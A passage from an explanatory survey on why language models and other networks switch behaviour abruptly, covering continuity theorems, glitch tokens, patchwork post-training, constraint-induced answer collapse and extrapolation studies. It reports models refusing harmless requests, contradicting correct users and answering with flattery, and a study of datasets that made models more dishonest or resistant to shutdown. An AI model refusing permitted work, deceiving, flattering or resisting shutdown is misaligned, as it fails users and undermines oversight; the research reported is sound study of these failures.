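
Pasten and colleagues say that a model has learned an infinite sequence if, from some point on, it always gives the correct next token the highest probability by some fixed margin. They use the theorem to prove that if a model can learn one sequence, it cannot learn any other sequence that is close enough to it, unless the two differ in only finitely many places.

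For example, compare a sequence of zeros with the sequence 1010010001…, in which each block of zeros is one longer than the last. The ones become rarer, so the share of positions where the two sequences differ approaches zero. Suppose a model has learned the all-zeros sequence. Just before a late 1 in the other sequence, its prompt is almost entirely zeros and ends in a zero, so by continuity it wrongly predicts another zero. This happens at infinitely many of the ones, so no model covered by the theorem can learn both sequences.

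By the same argument, a model can't learn every repeating pattern. If a pattern has a single 1 after every 999 zeros, or every 999,999, the 1 eventually becomes too rare to noticeably affect the model's output as the runs of zeros get longer. A model can still learn any finite collection of repeating patterns. It can also avoid the conflict if it favors the correct next token by a margin that shrinks as the prompt grows.

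To look for this effect, the researchers gave several models an instruction to continue a sequence, followed by 190 zeros. They made 100 variants by changing randomly chosen zeros to ones, leaving the last zero alone. Every model still predicted zero for every variant with one change, and all but two models did so with nine changes. Changes had the most effect near the end of the sequence and almost none near the beginning.

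This agrees with the theorem but doesn't show a failure, because zero is still the best guess after 181 zeros and nine ones in random places.

A test on computer code is better, because changing one token can change the correct answer. The researchers wrote 100 Python functions in two versions, one valid and one with a single wrong token that caused a syntax error, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. They asked each model whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B changed its answer between the two versions in 21% of the pairs. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with extensive training on code, never did. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family did better than smaller ones.

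On the same task, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out reasoning before they answer, did much better but still failed in at least 20% of cases. Both date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Continuity may not be the cause of these failures, since the model may just be bad at spotting syntax errors. When Llama 3 changed its answer, a one-token difference was enough, so the theorem's threshold for a change in output of that size must be less than one token in a prompt of that length. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect failure in other prompts of similar length.

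A third experiment follows the theorem more closely. Models were given ten repetitions of a pattern such as 0001. Most continued it correctly when the pattern was short, but failed once the pattern exceeded a certain length, which varied between models. Some models, including two small Gemmas, showed no such limit in the test.

### Irregular neighbourhoods around tokens

If tokens lay on a smooth surface in the embedding space, nearby tokens would be easy to compare and to move between. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether tokens lie on such a surface in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

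The test counts how many tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token. If the tokens are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling r quadruples the count. If they evenly fill a three-dimensional region, doubling r multiplies the count by eight. In d dimensions, the count grows as r^d, so a graph of its logarithm against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes suddenly at some distance, the number of dimensions seems to change there, which shouldn't happen near a point on a smooth, gently curved surface.

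At a significance level of 0.001, the test rejected a smooth surface around 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma's 32,016, 40 of Mistral's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia's 50,254. At least some of these irregularities are real, because Robinson and colleagues report p-values corrected for multiple testing, and the smallest are below one in a million. However, the numbers of rejections are close to what chance would produce without that correction, when about one smooth neighbourhood in 1,000 would fail the test.

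They also tested a looser hypothesis, that the number of dimensions can fall as r grows but cannot rise. It failed for only 19 tokens in GPT-2, one in Llemma, three in Mistral and none in Pythia. Some of these tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles, and the researchers suggest that this causes the irregularity. Llemma and Mistral share a token list but have different irregular tokens, so training must also play a part.

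Robinson and colleagues predict that models will give unstable answers to prompts that contain irregular tokens. They inferred this from a theorem and did not measure it. The theorem gives conditions under which a typical transformer preserves the shape of the token space in its output. The output must have more than 2wd/ℓ tokens but no more than w, where d is the dimension of a smooth surface that contains the tokens, w is the maximum prompt length and ℓ is the length of an embedding. For Mistral, with d estimated at 48 and both w and ℓ at 4,096, that means at least 97 tokens. Mistral and Pythia met the conditions with either of two estimates of d, but GPT-2 and Llemma met them with only one.

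Even where the conditions hold, an irregular shape need not make the output change abruptly. The graph of |x| has a corner at zero, but its slope is never more than 1 in size. Testing whether irregular tokens make answers less stable would require putting them into prompts and comparing the answers with those to matched prompts without them. The paper leaves this to future experiments.

### Stable regions inside the model

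Researchers have directly measured abrupt changes in a model's output by altering its internal activity. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded this vector after the first layer, at the last token of two prompts. They then replaced the first prompt's vector with each of 50 mixtures along the straight line from one vector to the other, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final output moved.

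One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", which call for different continuations, such as "quiet" and "a". As the researchers shifted the activity inside Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, from that of one prompt to that of the other, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, then barely changed again. Between two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers conclude that the space contains stable regions, in which the activity can move with little effect on the output, and that dissimilar prompts usually lie in different regions.

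These regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output seemed to cross one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign. Most of those switches must have changed the output very little.

Training produces the boundaries. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books and repeated the experiment on models at different stages of training. In models with random starting parameters, the output changed almost evenly along the line. The steepest part became steeper as training went on, and it was steeper in larger models. In OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, two-dimensional slices through the space changed from smooth gradients to patches with sharp edges, and some patches seemed to split in two. The researchers saw similar results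 in several other model families but not in Gemma.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found related structure in newer models, including Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. They rotated an activation vector without changing its length and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. The output changed slowly near activations from real text, but between two such activations there was usually a barrier, a region where it changed quickly. The output also changed slowly near artificial vectors with matching statistics, but there was usually no barrier between two of these. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly.

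Real activation vectors usually get longer at each layer, but many of the artificial ones got shorter at first. After several layers, their growth approached the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which later layers bring an unusual vector back towards familiar ones.

The boundaries affect what the model writes. Adding a suitable vector to the activations can make Llama continue English text in Chinese, but a fixed amount may push some activations too far and others not far enough. An alternative is to choose the amount for each token so that the activation lands in the middle of the slow area on the Chinese side. On text unlike the data used to tune the fixed amount, this reduced the share of tokens that came out in another script from 8.2% to 6.6%. The improvement is small, but it came from using the measured boundaries.

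### Tokens that training barely touched

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary, called glitch tokens, rarely appear in its training text. This can happen because developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A frequent string in the first collection gets its own token, but if cleaning removes most of its occurrences from the second, the token's embedding gets hardly any training. The programmer Simon Willison describes how GPT-4, when told to repeat " davidjl", produced strings such as "jndl" and "JDL". The token may come from the name of a Reddit user who posted more than 160,000 times in a forum devoted to counting.

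Researchers can look for such tokens by adding a few dummy tokens that never occur in the training text and checking which real tokens have similar embeddings. *MUTANT* (2025) used this method to compare two tokenizers that shared 90% of their tokens. The remaining 10% were more word fragments in the first tokenizer but could include multi-word tokens in the second. The model trained with the second tokenizer had far fewer real tokens with embeddings like those of the dummy tokens.

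If under-trained embeddings lie close together, continuity helps explain why a model confuses them. To repeat two such tokens correctly, the model would have to produce very different outputs from nearly identical inputs, which requires a steep slope. Training did little to create that slope because the tokens hardly ever appeared in the data.

The length of a token's embedding vector is another clue to how often the token appeared in training, because a common training rule shrinks parameters that receive no other updates. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used this to look for rare tokens in OpenAI's open-weight model and counted about 936 with very short embeddings, roughly 0.5% of the vocabulary. A commenter warned that length is only a rough guide to frequency because many things affect it.

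Wider definitions give much higher counts. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token on their lists, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one test on between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens. Many of these tokens may not be under-trained, because a model can use a word correctly without being able to spell it or count its letters. Character counting was the only failure for 15% to 29% of the tokens that failed, depending on the model.

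The problem still affects practical tasks. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fort awesome" described an icon library, but when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a fort-building game. They also sampled 2,000 failing tokens from each of five models and used them to test the models on answering questions, copying text and completing names in code. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 71% of the tokens.

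Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of the failures on average, without changing the model, by giving it the same text as different tokens. For each failing token, they searched for a sequence of other tokens that spelled exactly the same string and substituted it before the text reached the model. The fault in those cases lay in how the input represented the string, since the same model could handle the string in another form.

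It is harder to say how common the problem is in the leading commercial models. Tang and colleagues cite a strange response from Claude Opus 5 as a current example, but *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes a different problem. The prompt is just the words "see the below" and a dash, and the model apparently writes the missing text itself. All of the prompt's tokens are common, but a prompt can still be unfamiliar because it is unfinished.

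### Why a continuous model can still change abruptly

Marro and colleagues found gradual transitions between tokens, whereas Janiak and colleagues found sharp jumps between activations. The same curve can fit both descriptions, because a steep rise can look gradual up close and like a jump over the whole path. For example, a standard logistic curve could rise from almost 0 to almost 1 along a path of length 1, with a steepest slope of 6.2, the average that Marro and colleagues measured. It would climb from 10% to 90% over about 18% of the path and be nearly flat elsewhere.

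Continuity doesn't usefully limit how steeply a function can change between token embeddings. The embeddings are separate points, so a continuous function can match any finite table of tokens and outputs, however erratic. As with any gap in the data, the function has to be steeper between two embeddings that are closer together, for the same difference in output.

The theorem of Pasten and colleagues doesn't rule out the jumps either. It applies only when both prompts end in the same token, but Janiak and colleagues changed the last token in their examples. It also measures a change by the share of tokens replaced, regardless of their meaning. Replacing one word in a 200-token question changes about 0.5% of it, whether that word is "big" or "not". If the model's δ is smaller than that, the theorem doesn't limit how the response changes, so one feature of a prompt can still switch a model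 from one kind of answer to another.

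## Why do patchwork training sets make language models switch behaviour abruptly?

A language model's post-training largely determines which features of a prompt can switch it from one kind of answer to another. Post-training turns a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant. Developers assemble separate datasets for writing code, refusing harmful requests, correcting false claims, comforting people and other tasks, then train the model on the whole collection.

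Each dataset shows the model what to do in certain situations, but rarely where that behaviour should stop. If every prompt about explosives comes with a refusal, no example shows how to answer a question about their use in the history of mining. Prompts that fall between datasets are a gap in the training data, and the model's behaviour has to change somewhere in that gap.

Developers cannot fill every such gap with examples. Twenty yes-or-no features of a prompt, such as whether it sounds formal or contains a formula, can combine in just over a million (2^20) ways. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used about 940,000 examples in the first stage of post-training its open model Tülu 3, and more than 100,000 of those were two-part mathematics problems with much the same layout.

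### Ordinary prompts, wrong behaviour

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the title of their paper, *Chunky Post-Training*, as the name for what happens when a model learns accidental patterns from separate chunks of its training data. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a message from a parent who had accidentally locked their son in his room, it treated the message as an amusing riddle and explained that the boy was a donkey.

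OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for sunny, rainy and snowy days into Python code, apparently because the word "if" recurred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine web programming task that mentioned vouchers and invoices. Correcting people, solving riddles, writing code and refusing requests are all useful in the right context. Haiku could plainly do the sum, but something in the wording of the question triggered a correction.

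### How SURF searches for failures

The researchers found these cases with a program called SURF, short for Surfacing Unintended Response Failures. Its user describes a kind of failure in words, such as telling people they are wrong when they are right. SURF then repeats five steps:

1. It picks up to five attributes of a prompt from a long list, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the format of the answer".
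2. A language model writes a prompt that has all of them.
3. The model under test answers it.
4. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means an unmistakable failure.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight, which is the total score of the kept prompts that have it.

SURF picks attributes with larger weights more often in the next round. If one attribute belongs to two kept prompts, which scored 90 and 70, and another belongs only to one that scored 40, their weights are 160 and 40, so SURF picks the first four times as often. A round usually tests 360 prompts. The researchers usually ran 15 searches in parallel, and most settled after 5 to 15 rounds.

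For each model and each kind of failure, they then took the 75 top results and counted how many really were failures:

| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Ignoring distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
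| Contradicting a correct user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

Fifteen searches of ten rounds each try 54,000 prompts, and the table covers only the 75 that scored highest, so its figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that SURF found 75 harmless requests the model refused, but it may accept nearly all others. The low figures are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 may rarely refuse harmless requests, or the search may have missed the ones it refuses. The list of attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, which may have made failures easier to find in that model than in the others.

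### Wide regions with sharp edges

Murray and colleagues tested whether the prompts found by such searches still cause failures when reworded. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, made 20 reworded versions of each, and collected 100 answers to every version. Apart from the search for unneeded mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. The failures therefore occupy wide regions of the space of prompts rather than isolated points.

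Arithmetic shows how wide such a region can be. Haiku 4.5 rejected most correct sums of two small numbers, though oddly not some of those in which the numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. The researchers also asked it about 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. Of the 60 entries in their table, a few of which are repeats, 33 got a "no" every time, 16 never did, and only 11 fell in between. (One of the 33, "Is 2+5≠7?", deserves a "no".)

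The region is wide but has sharp edges, like the stable regions that other researchers found inside smaller models. The model always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Putting brackets around the sum, as in "Is (2+5)=7?", eliminated the error. Murray and colleagues could not find a rule of grammar or formatting that explained where the edges were.

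### Tracing a failure to its data

The researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3 because its post-training data are public. Their second program, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts with ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each answer, all written by a language model. It sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups by meaning.

Given a bad answer, TURF picks out the features most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers most similar to them. It then counts how many of the prompts for those answers belong to each group. The probable trigger is the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

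Tülu 3, for example, sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. The group for highly formal and elaborate vocabulary scored 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also learned from just 220 examples that Ai2 had made it, and it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

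Accidental patterns can also lower test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Most answers in that dataset used a Python algebra package, which the finished model cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the package 50% more often, made up its output, and got more answers wrong.

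They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a dataset that calls for one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different post-training, hardly changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

### What happened when researchers changed the data

TURF finds correlations, so Murray and colleagues trained new models on altered data to test for causes. One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back. About 250 are questions about when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that reject the false premise. But the finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

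Those 250 examples are equally consistent with a rule of rejecting false claims about inventions and a rule of rejecting any question of the form "When did X invent Y?" Only questions of that form that contain true claims can distinguish the two rules.

Models rejected true inventions less often when the researchers removed some of the false ones from the data or added true ones with correct answers. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so these changes did little to reduce correct rejections. Leaving out the whole dataset of 11,000 prompts lowered the background rate of wrong rejections, which suggests that examples about other subjects had contributed to it.

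A second experiment examined Tülu 3's meaningless habit of often ending answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, 93% of the matching examples ended the same way. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When only some of the examples contained the phrase, models used it more often as that share increased. A model's behaviour can therefore change gradually with the balance of its data, even though the change looks abrupt when nearly all the examples follow the same pattern.

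Adding text before a question also weakened these habits. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true inventions when an unrelated example conversation came first, and even when the earlier conversation contained a rejection. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the habit for short questions on their own, so any extra text made the prompt less like its training examples. If so, the failure is worst on the most familiar form of the question, and a detector of unfamiliar prompts would miss it. Claude models also failed much less often when given the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them.

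### When a small constraint ruins the answer

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, studied another abrupt change, in which the answer stays mostly correct but loses much of its content. They asked 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, and added a constraint such as "Do not use any commas in your response." They tested eight such constraints on seven models released in 2024 and 2025.

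GPT-4o compared each constrained answer with an unconstrained one and rated how thoroughly both covered the subject. The constraints lowered the ratings by 17% for Mistral 7B, the least affected model, and by 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B, the most affected. Ratings fell more for Llama 3.3 70B than for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Ten human evaluators found similar losses in the three models they checked, and those models' constrained answers kept only about half of the factual claims in their unconstrained ones.

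The losses look like a switch to a different kind of answer. Llama 3.1 8B lost 31.0% when it had to avoid commas and 31.7% when it had to avoid both commas and colons. It lost 25.6% even when it had to avoid semicolons, which most explanations can do without. This suggests that the added instruction can trigger a short answer almost regardless of what it forbids. None of the eight constraints was a neutral sentence, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding an instruction from the effect of what it forbids.

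The models could give much fuller answers. When the researchers let them answer freely first and then rewrite the answer to meet the constraint, Llama kept 96% of the original length, Mistral 91% and Qwen 59%. When the constraint was in the original question, their answers were only 49%, 52% and 13% as long as the unconstrained ones. The researchers conclude that the models plan a short answer from the start. The researchers could also predict an answer's length fairly well from the model's internal activity before it wrote a word. But two thirds of the prompts in that test had a constraint, so detecting the constraint would be enough to predict a shorter answer.

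One possible explanation is that long text without commas is too unusual for a model to write. The researchers tested this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. They used base models, which have had no post-training, to score the texts:

| Model | Ordinary answer | Short constrained answer | Full answer rewritten under the constraint |
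|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

For Llama, the full rewritten answers had hardly higher perplexity than ordinary ones, so unfamiliar text cannot be the main cause. It may be part of the cause for Qwen, whose rewritten answers had about two and a half times the usual perplexity. But Qwen's short answers had higher perplexity than its full ones, so it was not simply producing the more probable text. Mistral's short answers had lower perplexity than its full ones.

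The perplexity test does not rule out a gap in the post-training data, because it measures how unfamiliar the answer is to a base model, not how unfamiliar the prompt is to the model after post-training. A detailed question with a ban on commas may resemble nothing in the data used to train the model to write thorough answers, even if the base model was trained on plenty of text without commas.

Base models coped better with the constraints than the finished assistants did. Their ratings fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen. Their ratings had less room to fall, because their unconstrained answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the assistants. But the difference between Qwen's base model and its assistant is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Post-training had also made the Qwen assistant's answers depend on their opening words.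 When an instruction ruled out openings such as "Certainly!", the assistant's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113.

### How much change a model can take

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, each with five levels of increasing size, to produce 4,473 test questions. The paper defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the originals, so its threshold was an accuracy of about 78%.

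| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Different formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Extra background text | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
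| No possible answer | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

Paraphrasing and reformatting never pushed any of the models past its threshold. Murray and colleagues similarly found that rewording seldom corrects a wrong behaviour. In both studies, models usually stayed in the same mode, right or wrong, when the wording changed.

Conflicting instructions affected every model. They ranged from a mild suggestion at level 1, through a hint to use the wrong operation at level 2, to a fake administrator's command at level 5. Post-training teaches a model both to solve the problem and to follow instructions, which conflict here. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that contradictions and refusals directly oppose being helpful, which may make it harder for a model to learn where they should stop.

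The last row needs more caution because its levels are five kinds of unanswerable question, not increasing amounts of one change. Each of the four models identified at least 92% of the problems that lacked essential information. Three of them identified only 7% to 8% of the problems with an impossible premise, while Phi-4-mini identified 47%. The prompt included a request for a final number, which may have made the models less likely to reject a problem.

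A collapse point does not prove that accuracy dropped abruptly, since a steady decline would also eventually cross the 80% line. Averaged over all seven kinds of change, accuracy fell gradually up to level 4 and then sharply at level 5. But level 5 contains the impossible premises, so much of that drop comes from a different kind of question.

### Missing data or the training method?

The experiments on Tülu 3 are the best evidence that gaps in the data cause these switches, because the researchers changed the examples but kept the training method the same. The commercial models they tested date from late 2025, but similar problems have appeared since. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used what it learned from this in the post-training of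 Opus 4.8.

Such data can look harmless. Ye and colleagues built a program that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, and it found 6,575 of them for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials in a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers identified a behaviour that the data would cause. Guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model scored 86%. The program tested each dataset by training a small model on only its roughly 150 examples, so the effects might be weaker if those examples were part of a large mixture.

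The training method can also cause problems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, to teach a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned these creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

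OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which reinforced the habit the reward had created. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

Preference training has a related weakness because it shows a model which of two answers people preferred, but not why. *Post-Training Is Where Models Learn Bad Habits* describes an audit by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) of Dolci, an open collection of such pairs. For some physics questions, the preferred answers were also more flattering. Changing the reward restored the model's refusals of harmful requests, but attempts to remove the flattery on physics questions only partly worked. *Tie training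 can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* proposes adding pairs of equally good answers to teach the model to give less weight to irrelevant differences between them.

Tülu 3 lets researchers partly separate the two causes, because Ai2 released versions from before and after its preference training and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues found that these later stages strengthened some accidental habits and weakened others but generally did not remove them. The habits also persisted in the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. In Tülu 3, the examples determined which features of a prompt triggered a switch, and the later training changed how strongly they did so. The collapse under small constraints is harder to attribute to one cause, because base models and finished assistants differ in both training data and training method.

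## How erratic are the failures in practice, and does more data end them?

Murray and colleagues traced many of Tülu 3's strange answers, which had looked arbitrary, to patterns in its training data. Other networks' failures may also be less erratic than a list of their worst mistakes suggests. If so, it should be easier to predict when they will fail and which new examples would help.

### Falling back on one answer

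Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) present the best evidence that these failures are regular in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often approach a single constant. This constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the prediction that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input.

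The optimal constant solution depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average of the training labels. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes each get 10%. For networks that predict a bell curve instead of a single number, it is the curve with the mean and spread of all the training labels.

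The researchers tested the idea with these three losses on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions, as well as Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included drawings, blurred faces and reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's score was 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. As this score rose, the neural networks' average prediction moved closer to the optimal constant solution.

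Networks that predicted a bell curve gave a wider spread on unfamiliar inputs, so at least one of their outputs grew. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a network's outputs just shrink towards zero. Shrinking could explain the behaviour of classifiers when the classes are equally common, because scores of zero give every class the same probability, which is the optimal constant solution in that case.

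The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which would bring their predictions closer to the constant even if the reviews were familiar.

### Why the signal fades

A trained layer responds mainly to the few directions in which its training inputs varied. For example, a unit with weights 2 and 0 and a constant of 0.5 outputs 2.5 if it receives (1, 0) from the previous layer. If it receives (0, 1), a vector of the same length, it outputs only the constant, 0.5. When this happens in layer after layer, the final output depends much more on the constants than on the input.

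Kang and colleagues measured this fading in networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs. The more they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the weaker the signals in the later layers became. They also calculated the networks' outputs with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and these were close to the optimal constant solution.

Their theory explains only part of this. For a simplified ReLU network that separates two classes, they prove that training produces layers that respond to very few directions, and that the final constant depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. This constant approximates the optimal constant solution if those examples contain the two classes in about the same proportions as the whole dataset, but they may not.

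This is compatible with the theorems that a ReLU network's output continues in a straight line far from the data and that its confidence approaches 100%, because the two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. The theorems keep an input's direction fixed and increase its length without limit, whereas the theory of Kang and colleagues limits the length to 1 and changes the direction.

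The same network can give smaller outputs on unfamiliar inputs and still give large ones when those inputs are scaled up. If a ReLU network has no added constants, multiplying its input by 1,000 also multiplies its output by 1,000. Suppose a familiar picture gives an output of 1 and an unfamiliar one of the same length gives 0.01. The output is smaller for the unfamiliar picture, as Kang and colleagues predict, but multiplying that picture by 1,000 would give an output of 10. Real pictures can't be scaled up like this, but inputs with no upper limit, such as prices, can.

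Networks may also move only part of the way towards the optimal constant solution. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, averaged 46% confidence on blurred noise, far above the roughly 10% that the constant solution would give.

### Using the constant to encourage caution

If a network tends to return to a known answer, its designers can try to make that answer a safe one. Suppose a program earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. It should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right, because at 80% its expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as for declining.

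Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points it would earn for each possible choice, including declining to label the picture. A correct label earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4. With ten equally common classes, giving every picture the same label would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best single choice for all pictures was to decline. The network declined more often as the test pictures became less familiar. An ordinary classifier never declined, because its training did not include that option. The two did about equally well on familiar pictures, but the network trained to predict points earned many more on unfamiliar ones. The researchers don't claim that this is the best way to make a network abstain.

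They also found exceptions. When they altered digits to fool the classifier, its internal signals became stronger and its predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs returned to the constant when the faces were blurred, but predicted higher ages when random pixels were replaced with noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a confident error if it contains something the network responds to strongly. The general trend is also an average over many inputs, so it does not guarantee a cautious response to any one of them.

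### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Another regularity appears when researchers compare many models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but the models that did best on the old pictures generally also did best on the new ones.

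Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern for larger shifts, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled the axes, the points lay close to a straight line, regardless of the models' architecture, training time or amount of training data. A developer could use a new model's accuracy on familiar data to estimate how much accuracy it would lose on the shifted data.

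More data of the same kind usually moves a model along this line, while more varied data can lift it above the line. CLIP, for example, did better on drawings and other shifted pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested several possible causes of this robustness, including the size of CLIP's training set and its use of captions. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause and that the others contributed little or nothing.

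The relationship does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found little correlation on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, or on images with some kinds of artificial damage. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported real datasets on which the two accuracies were inversely related, and suggested that earlier studies had missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that wrong labels and irrelevant features can together reverse the relationship. A network can memorise the wrong labels by using the irrelevant features, which does little harm on familiar data but causes errors when those features change.

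The line also describes accuracy averaged over a whole test set, so a model can fail completely on a rare kind of input and still have an excellent average.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a clear example. Conventional weather models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from records of past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. Most predict the weather a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step.

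In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, after removing every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version on a dataset of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starts.

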